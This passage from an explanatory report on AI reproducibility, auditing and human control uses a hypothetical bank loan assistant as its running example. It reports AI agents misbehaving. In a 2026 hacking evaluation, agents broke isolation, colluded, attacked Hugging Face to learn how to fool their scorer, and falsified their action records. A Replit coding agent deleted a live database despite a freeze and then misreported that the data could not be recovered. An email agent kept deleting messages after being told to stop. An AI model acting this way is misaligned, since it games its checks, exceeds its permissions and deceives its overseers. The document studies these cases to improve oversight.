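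Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the variation from the token probabilities in a single run. If the model company returns these, and "lend" has a probability of 2%, the bank learns from one run roughly what it would otherwise need hundreds to establish. But this works only if the decision rests on that one token. A model that reasons before it answers may decide in an early sentence, after which "refuse" looks almost certain. The bank would then have to examine the whole chain of reasoning, or go back to counting the results of repeated runs.

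The same arithmetic applies to any tolerance the bank sets, such as the same recommendation in at least 95 runs out of 100. A file whose recommendation flips in 2% of runs will pass that test about 98% of the time. One that flips in 10% of runs should fail, but it will still pass about 6% of the time. That may be acceptable for a routine check, but the bank should calculate these pass rates before it adopts the rule.

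A small flip rate also adds up over many files. If one in twenty of the assistant's 10,000 daily files has a flip rate of 2%, about ten of those 500 applicants get a recommendation each day that a rerun would probably reverse.

### Should regulators demand identical outputs?

The argument for requiring identical outputs has four premises:

1. An outsider must be able to check an AI system's result without having to trust the firm that produced it.
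2. The most direct check is to run the system again and compare.
3. If outputs can vary legitimately, a mismatch proves little, because the firm can always blame chance.
4. Engineers can now make outputs identical at a tolerable cost.

Regulators should therefore demand identical outputs, at least for important decisions.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) makes a similar case, mainly about how developers build models. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only way to audit one is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Hatta would require a bit-for-bit match, but would let developers use a stated numerical tolerance and a statistical test where the model's scale makes an exact match infeasible. Hatta accepts that fully reproducing the largest models is too expensive to ask of most organisations at 2026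 prices.

European medicines regulators have gone further in one field. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data, the draft allowed only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It said that manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, for such purposes. In less critical uses, trained staff had to make sure that the output was suitable. (The final text may differ from the consultation draft.)

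The rule makes sense on a production line. A model that inspects vials for cracks is typically small, does one narrow job and runs on the manufacturer's own machines, so the manufacturer can freeze it. In lending, the same rule would prohibit the loan assistant in its present form, because the assistant samples its output and the bank can't control the server.

The third premise is the strongest, because if outputs are identical by design, one changed character proves that something in the set-up has changed. The bank could send the same twenty test files to the model company every morning and notice an unannounced update the same day. With ordinary sampling, the bank would need many runs and a statistical test to detect a small change, and the company could still dispute the result.

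The fourth premise holds for an organisation that runs its own model and can accept slower answers. It is weaker for the bank, which depends on a supplier to offer the feature, leave the hardware and software unchanged, and keep running the old version for as long as complaints may arrive.

The second premise overstates what a rerun can show. A matching output confirms that the system produces this result from this input. It doesn't show whether the input was right or the result was fair, which is what the applicant is complaining about.

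Fairness does provide a separate argument for identical outputs, since it seems wrong that two people with exactly the same file could get different recommendations by the luck of a draw. But removing the draw doesn't remove the arbitrariness. At a near-tie, a deterministic system always comes down on the same side, perhaps because of a rounding error, and an applicant who earns one euro more may land on the other side. Variation at least makes such cases visible. If the assistant ran each file three times, it would disagree with itself on 72% of the files where the model is split 60 to 40. The bank could send those to an officer without a recommendation. (It would catch only about 6% of the files that flip 2% of the time.)

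### Bounded variation instead

The alternative is to define reproducibility as bounded variation under fixed test conditions, which is close to Bisconti and Galisai's definition. The bank would fix in advance the test files, versions, settings, number of runs and share of runs that must agree. An examiner could then repeat the test and expect results within the same limits. But somebody has to choose those limits, and a firm that chooses its own has an incentive to make them loose.

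In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to aiming for identical outputs. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that forcing it to give only one hides that range from testers. A dangerous reply with a probability of one in a thousand may never appear if the software always picks the most likely token, so the system looks safer than it is. The researchers would aim for stable distributions and for answers that keep the same meaning even when the wording varies.

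One study tested 17 models on four standard language tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero, then ten times at temperature 0.7, with the most common answer counted. Accuracy generally held up better on the reworded questions with this majority vote. One Claude model, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with the vote and 79% to 82% without it.

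This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of determinism, because one method got ten attempts and the other got one. Voting may well account for the gain. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also old.

The warning about safety tests is sound, but it applies to testing with a single output, which reproducibility doesn't require. Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration illustrates that sampling with a fixed seed is repeatable. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, a tester could run a file with 1,000 different seeds, see the range of outputs, and later repeat any of those runs exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some scientific audits, but they oppose making determinism the norm for deployment and evaluation.

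A sensible rule for regulators would therefore require bounded variation and complete records from everyone. It would require identical outputs only where a firm controls the machines and a mismatch would be valuable evidence. For the loan assistant, the records matter most, because an examiner with a full log can settle the March complaint even if the model's output varies.

### The same mistake every time

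Suppose the bank gets the March model, the recorded inputs and a server that gives identical outputs. It runs the complainant's file 149 times, and every draft says "refuse" and cites the old 35% limit.

All 149 drafts are wrong because the recorded inputs included the outdated policy page, and a faithful rerun repeats the error. The bank would find the error by replacing only that page with revision 7 and running the file again, but only if somebody already suspected the page.

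## Auditability: checking the system from outside

The bank supplied everything the refused applicant has learned about her case, including the log, the policy history and the 149 identical drafts. She might reasonably doubt that the bank will investigate its mistake on her application well, and want someone independent to check its claims.

### What an audit needs

An outside examiner needs a precise claim, a criterion to judge it by, evidence, access to that evidence, and the freedom to report the result. Suppose the bank claims that on 12 March the assistant applied the lending policy then in force. The criterion is that the assistant fetched the revision approved for that date. The examiner searches the log and the policy history, finds that the assistant fetched revision 6 when revision 7 was the approved one, and tells the regulator that the claim is false.

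If the bank claims only that it "uses AI responsibly", no log entry can show that the claim is false. The examiner could write a whole report about committees and training courses without finding the old policy page.

Even a precise claim needs a criterion for passing, and somebody has to set it before seeing the figures. Otherwise the bank can choose a criterion it passes. Suppose the bank claims that the assistant treats men and women alike, and the log records that it recommends lending to 71% of men and 69% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.97, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the bank easily passes by that criterion. But over a month with 150,000 applicants of each sex, a gap of two percentage points is about twelve standard errors, far too large to be chance, so the bank would fail if it had promised equal rates.

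Without evidence, the examiner can see that the refusal looks wrong but cannot tell what caused it. The bank would have had the same problem if it had deleted its logs after six months.

Even if the evidence exists, the examiner may not have access to it. Suppose the bank made 3,000 refusals one day in March, 50 of them wrongful, and hands over ten. If the bank picked them, all ten may be sound. Even a random ten would include none of the wrongful refusals about 85% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the examiner needs to draw a random sample of 179 from the complete list.

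Finally, suppose the examiner finds the 1,500 people affected, but the contract lets the bank approve the report. The bank removes the paragraph about them as commercially sensitive. Readers of the published version learn about a mistake with one applicant and can't tell whether the audit found anything else.

The companies that build the most advanced models often fall short on the first two requirements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that these companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. These companies are harder to audit than the bank, whose lending policy contains numbers an examiner can check.

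### When a log entry becomes evidence

Audit evidence is the information an auditor bases a conclusion on, and a log entry is rarely enough by itself. The entry "Section 4.2, revision 6" is accurate, but the examiner needs the policy history to check whether revision 6 was the right one. The examiner must also confirm that the entry came from the assistant that handled the application and that nobody has altered it since, which is much easier if the bank keeps tamper-evident records.

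An entry can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The officer's 41 seconds show that she opened the draft before deciding, but not that she reviewed it. Even a complete set of entries for one applicant provides almost no evidence about the other 9,999 applicants that day.

The examiner should also ask where the evidence comes from. If the bank's engineers misunderstood their own system, the bank's log and explanation could match and both be wrong. The model company received the text of the policy page in the request, so its copy would be useful independent confirmation, but it may well have deleted that copy by October.

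### Levels of access

How much an examiner can check depends on how far inside the organisation the examiner can get.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented applications and compare the answers | What happened in March |
| Documents the bank selects | Read how the bank says it built and tested the assistant | What the bank left out |
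| Direct search of logs and records | Draw random samples and trace the March refusal to its causes | Why staff acted as they did |
| The model itself and its training data | Rerun the March model and look for causes inside it | How the bank used the output |
| Staff and internal messages | Ask why nobody told the engineers about revision 7 | What people have forgotten or won't admit |

To investigate the complaint about the March refusal, the examiner mainly needs to search the records and talk to staff. Access to the model, which only the model company could grant, would matter more if the assistant had received the right policy and still got the answer wrong.

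Outside evaluators of advanced models have often been able to do little more than query a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer, but its case is strong.

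AI developers have started to move in this direction. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026.

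Readers of an audit need to know how much assurance it provides. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Publishing an audit's level would stop a company from presenting a week's work on selected documents as a full inspection.

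### New York's compulsory bias audits

Requiring audits doesn't guarantee that they happen. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for interview, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Local Law 144 requires this calculation but doesn't set a minimum ratio or oblige an employer to drop a tool that scores badly. Any consequences of a low ratio depend on other discrimination laws.

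In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. So an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

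Employers have good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Posting a poor ratio helps anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination, while the penalty for not posting is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Candidates often don't know that software screened them. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

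The city could close part of the gap by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool. Failing to declare would then be a violation that anyone could spot, and making a false declaration would be riskier for an employer than posting nothing is now.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The most demanding test of auditability so far involved OpenAI's own experiments. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack, using an exam called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, each on its own task, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

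According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July.

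OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They spent six days on site over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text, and they also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

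OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal anything. OpenAI set the dates. The table compares OpenAI's account of events with what the investigators could examine.

| 2026 | Event | Open to the investigators? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet | No |
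| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | Within the dates, but they saw almost no data from before 7 July |
| 27 June | An alert goes off; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Not OpenAI's response |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline | Not OpenAI's response |
| 7–13 July | Tests resume; agents set up a new message board and attack Hugging Face | Yes |
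| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | No |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects, traces and discloses the attack | No |

Within those limits, the investigators changed the accepted account of the attack. Early reports described agents trying to steal the exam's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and their reasoning text showed that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of how the answers were obtained.

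### What the limits did to the findings

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than thirty working years for the full set. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

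One of these analysis agents left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious. The investigators worried that such summaries made the attackers look more innocent or more impressive than they were.

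The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this. The message count is still fairly reliable, because a simple program can count most of the messages. Claims about what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve depend much more on the analysis agents' judgement, although the investigators read selected passages themselves.

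Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the team found little sign that the agents had human readers in mind. But the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, so 7% is a minimum, and skilful falsification might be undetectable.

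Wijk and colleagues answer that agents are unlikely to have jumped from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving some cases in between. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied but weaker for the following days, when agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems and the investigators had no transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after that access began, so the team can't rule out that agents edited old messages. Tamper-evident storage would have revealed such edits, though not entries that were false from the start. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

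OpenAI's control over the data mattered most at the beginning. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way may overrepresent the worst agents and can't show how many others stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the message board.

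The investigators tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, about 1,900, could have come from agents they never saw. So few messages wouldn't change the general picture, but they could include an important exchange.

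They also couldn't run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With the model, the investigators could have repeated the exam with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated. Instead, they could report what the agents wrote and did, but could only suggest causes. METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to find out what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

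The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators therefore write mostly about the agents and say very little about the company, so their silence on the June alert does not imply approval.

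Redaction affected readers more than investigators. The private version of the report contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, which is better than relying on OpenAI's.

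### Was it independent?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read the records. Fortune also reported another episode, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose. No one could have expected an investigation confined to one week in July to find it.

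Two other experts said in Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

The investigators reply that they took no payment, although they accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data, and they call the company "very forthcoming". But they write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

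Investigators who wanted to flatter OpenAI would hardly have written that footnote. But it confirms the critics' main point, that the company's power to refuse the next investigation influenced this one. The findings about the agents still deserve a good deal of trust, because they are detailed, their weaknesses are disclosed, and some of them are embarrassing for OpenAI. The report can't serve as an audit of OpenAI, since its terms ruled out judging the company's conduct.

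OpenAI is the main source for that conduct. Its report contains some damaging facts, including the staff advice on 27 June that the run need not stop and an admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But as Forlini notes, it left out the instructions it gave the agents, and it published none of the code and system evidence that Hugging Face had included in its own account. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its report, but they didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

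Nobody else has yet been able to fill the gap. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president did appear, and his written statement stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators therefore heard from the outsiders OpenAI had admitted on its own terms, but not from OpenAI. A lawsuit filed the day before the hearing might eventually bring out more documents, since courts can order companies to produce them.

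OpenAI has since let outsiders examine one subject that the August investigation excluded. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. They had much more time for the amount of material than the August investigators did, but OpenAI was again free to refuse access.

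### Reasons for restricting access

Companies have real secrets to protect, such as a model's raw reasoning and the details of its training, which is presumably why OpenAI limited the quotations. But this justifies restricting what investigators publish more than what they read. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted transcripts to analyse at its offices, and the public report still protected the company's methods. The weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI decided what counted as secret. A regulator or another neutral party could settle disputed redactions, and the report could mark every redaction.

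Most of the bank's confidential information is about its customers. The bank can replace names with codes before the examiner searches the log, and reveal an identity only when the examiner needs to contact someone.

Security is a stronger reason. Every outsider with access gives attackers another target, and attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The July transcripts also contain working attack methods that nobody should circulate. These risks justify making investigators work on the company's premises and machines. They may also justify keeping the main research model switched off, since its agents had just broken out of an isolated test. But if the company keeps the model off, it should accept that the cause of the behaviour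 remains unproven, and it shouldn't claim to have fixed the problem based only on its own analysis.

Cost is the least convincing of the three for a large developer. Six days of analysis used about $67,000 of computing a day, which is trivial next to the cost of training an advanced model. Staff time is harder to spare during an emergency, although nine researchers found the time. The same bill could ruin a small company, so regulators should match the depth of an audit to the harm a system can do.

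The bank can't object to the audit on grounds of cost. At fifteen minutes for each of the 179 sampled refusals, the examiner needs about 45 hours, roughly a week's work for one person, provided that the bank kept the log and lets the examiner choose the files.

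## Control: limiting, stopping and reversing what the system does

An examiner can establish that the bank wrongly refused about 1,500 people in March. Correcting those refusals and stopping the next fault sooner depend on how much control the bank's staff have over the assistant.

In governance, "control" has its ordinary meaning and covers five powers. An organisation can have any of them without the others. AI safety researchers also use the word for methods of containing a model that works against its overseers.

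| Power | What must exist technically | What shows that someone used it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in advance | Permissions enforced by software outside the model | A dated list of permissions, and log entries for blocked requests |
| Approve an action | A step the system can't pass until a named person decides on that exact action | Who approved what, when, and what their screen showed |
| Stop | A switch that works whatever the model does, and another way to handle the waiting work | The time of the order and of the system's last action |
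| Reverse | A saved earlier state, and a corrective step for each outside effect | The original decision, the correction, and when the affected person heard |
| Decide what changes go live | One release route that nobody can bypass | The version, its test results, its approver, and confirmation that it arrived |

The bank recorded who approved revision 7 of its lending policy, but nobody confirmed that the revision had reached the assistant, so the March fault ran for weeks.

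### Two agents that deleted real data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites the case in its discussion of human oversight.

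The missing control was a limit set before the agent acted. The agent had permission to delete the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, which a model can act against even after reading it. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The deletion had been reversible all along, but a user who trusted the agent's account would never have tried to reverse it.

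*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar incident, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She had no enforced approval step and no working stop switch. An order typed into the chat is just more text for the model to interpret, so a stop switch has to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

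### Undoing an action

Stopping an agent does not undo the damage it has already done. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that software can block a tool call only until it leaves the system. After that, someone has to compensate for the call, which requires a copy of the earlier state and a corrective action for each outside effect, such as a refund for a payment.

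Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Tallam proposes that organisations classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and require explicit authorisation for any they can't compensate. A loan refusal is partly compensable. The bank can lend to the applicant in October, but it can't undo all the harm caused by seven months without the loan. Reversal is also harder if other agents have since changed the same records. Tallam has built and measured only the component that makes the decisions, and acknowledges that working systems fall furthest short of the design on rollback.

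The design also includes milder interventions, such as pausing an agent or narrowing its permissions. If a manager had discovered the failed update on 12 March, halting the assistant would have kept thousands of applicants waiting. The manager could instead have blocked its refusals and let it continue drafting approvals. Those approvals would have been correct under the new 40% limit, because anyone who passed the old 35% limit would also pass the new one.

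### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system "in a safe state".

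The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. For other systems, the measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article doesn't define a safe state. For the bank, it would presumably mean that officers decide applications without drafts, which works only if they still know how to do so.

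Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trained employee who may not overrule a draft doesn't meet that standard. In the text published by the European Commission, a deployer with reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must also inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Financial services rules can take the place of the monitoring duty, but a bank would be unwise to assume that they also excuse it from suspending a faulty system.

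Punzi and colleagues turn these provisions into questions an examiner could ask. Can overseers override the system outside exceptional cases fixed in advance? Does more than one person oversee each case? How does the system log an override? A log with no overrides could mean either that the assistant is very good or that the override function doesn't work.

### Where to put the reviewers

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) distinguishes three ways to place human review, according to how autonomous and how critical an action is. The bank examples below are invented.

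| When a person reviews | Suitable actions | At the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Irreversible ones | Sending a refusal or paying out a loan | Slow, and people start approving by reflex |
| Soon after, by a deadline | Reversible ones of moderate risk | Asking an applicant for another payslip | Harm can spread before the deadline |
| Later, from a sample | Frequent ones of low risk | Summarising a completed application for the archive | Finds harm to one person late or never |

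One system Paul and Nandy examined was an advisory chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day without prior review. Its team checked 50 of them, or 0.4%, which Paul and Nandy call far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality. The ability to detect a deviation depends more on the number of answers checked than on the percentage. A random sample of 50 would probably include a faulty answer if 5% of all answers were faulty, but the team would need about 290 to distinguish a fault rate of 10% from the usual 5% with a 5% risk of error either way.

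For agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. The difficulty is keeping the number sent to a person small. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative can be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told them too little, for example by asking them to approve a setup script without showing what it would do to their files. (These are reports of trouble, so they don't show how often approval works.)

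*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that even well-informed approvals can miss the combined effect of several actions. Suppose a later version of the assistant is allowed to read bank statements and email brokers. An officer could reasonably approve each action and still let an applicant's statements leave the bank. Tallam's design tracks the session so that software can forbid an agent to send anything outside once it has read confidential material.

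### Fifty hours of review a day

Suppose the bank refers 5% of its 10,000 daily applications to a central credit team before anyone decides. At six minutes each, those 500 cases take 50 hours. If each reviewer spends six and a quarter hours a day on cases, the bank needs eight reviewers.

| Reviewers | Time per case if they clear the queue | Backlog after 20 working days at six minutes per case |
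|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 min | 0 |
| 7 | 5 min 15 s | 1,250 |
| 5 | 3 min 45 s | 3,750 |
| 3 | 2 min 15 s | 6,250 |

Even eight reviewers have no spare time, and the bank needs ten if the share of referred cases rises to 6%. Paul and Nandy include a check that compares reviewers' capacity with their queue. The bank should also record the time spent on each case, because three reviewers who rush will keep the queue empty and appear to be coping.

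The amount of human review needed can also depend heavily on the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. If the bank's applications showed a similar gap, it would have to review 960 more cases a day, which would take about fifteen more reviewers. Before signing a contract, a bank choosing between two models should measure how much review each one needs.

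### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

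The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

At four rules per person, that group had 35 people, who faced 245 overreaching actions, so about 60% went through. By the same calculation, roughly 40% got past the people who checked every action. The participants were supervising a simulation and had nothing of their own to lose, so trained loan officers may well do better.

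Some evidence suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a general public sample followed incorrect advice from an AI system, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. It also leaves out people who miss a problem because the system never mentioned it.

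The design of the form also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the bank lets an officer accept a draft with one click but requires a written paragraph to overrule it, errors are more likely to go uncorrected.

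Reviewers don't always defer, though. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and other recent studies found frequent overrides. But frequent overrides aren't necessarily correct. In one experiment the review covers, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still less accurately than the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier habits.

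So the bank can't infer how good its reviewers are from how often they disagree with the assistant. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing. The bank could test its reviewers by planting drafts with known errors among the referred cases. If the team caught 12 of 20, its true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, so the test needs to be larger. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%.

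### Deciding which changes go live

The bank must control changes to the standing instructions, the document collection, the settings and the tools, as well as the model. Each change needs a proposer, a test against a fixed set of files, a named approver and a way to restore the old version. Routine updates, such as the nightly policy copy, can have standing approval as long as software confirms that each one arrived.

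The AI Act treats a high-risk system as new and requires another conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the requirement applies even if the same deployer continues to use the system.

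It is often hard to tell which side of the line a change falls on. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, uses the example of a system that ranks job applicants. Its unclear cases include retraining the system on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off, and a vendor replacing the underlying model. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the question when the paper appeared in June.

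Paul and Nandy give an example of a change that was not reassessed. The advisory chatbot's document collection was rebuilt every week, and over six weeks the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. They argue that rebuilding a collection doesn't meet the threshold for reassessment because the model's weights stay the same. That reading is probably too narrow, since the Act's definition doesn't mention weights and depends on whether the change affects compliance. CERRE counts new data sources and revised instructions among the changes that might affect it.

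A provider can reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance. The Act expressly exempts predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn in use. The loan assistant doesn't learn in use, but the general definition also excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan contains a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

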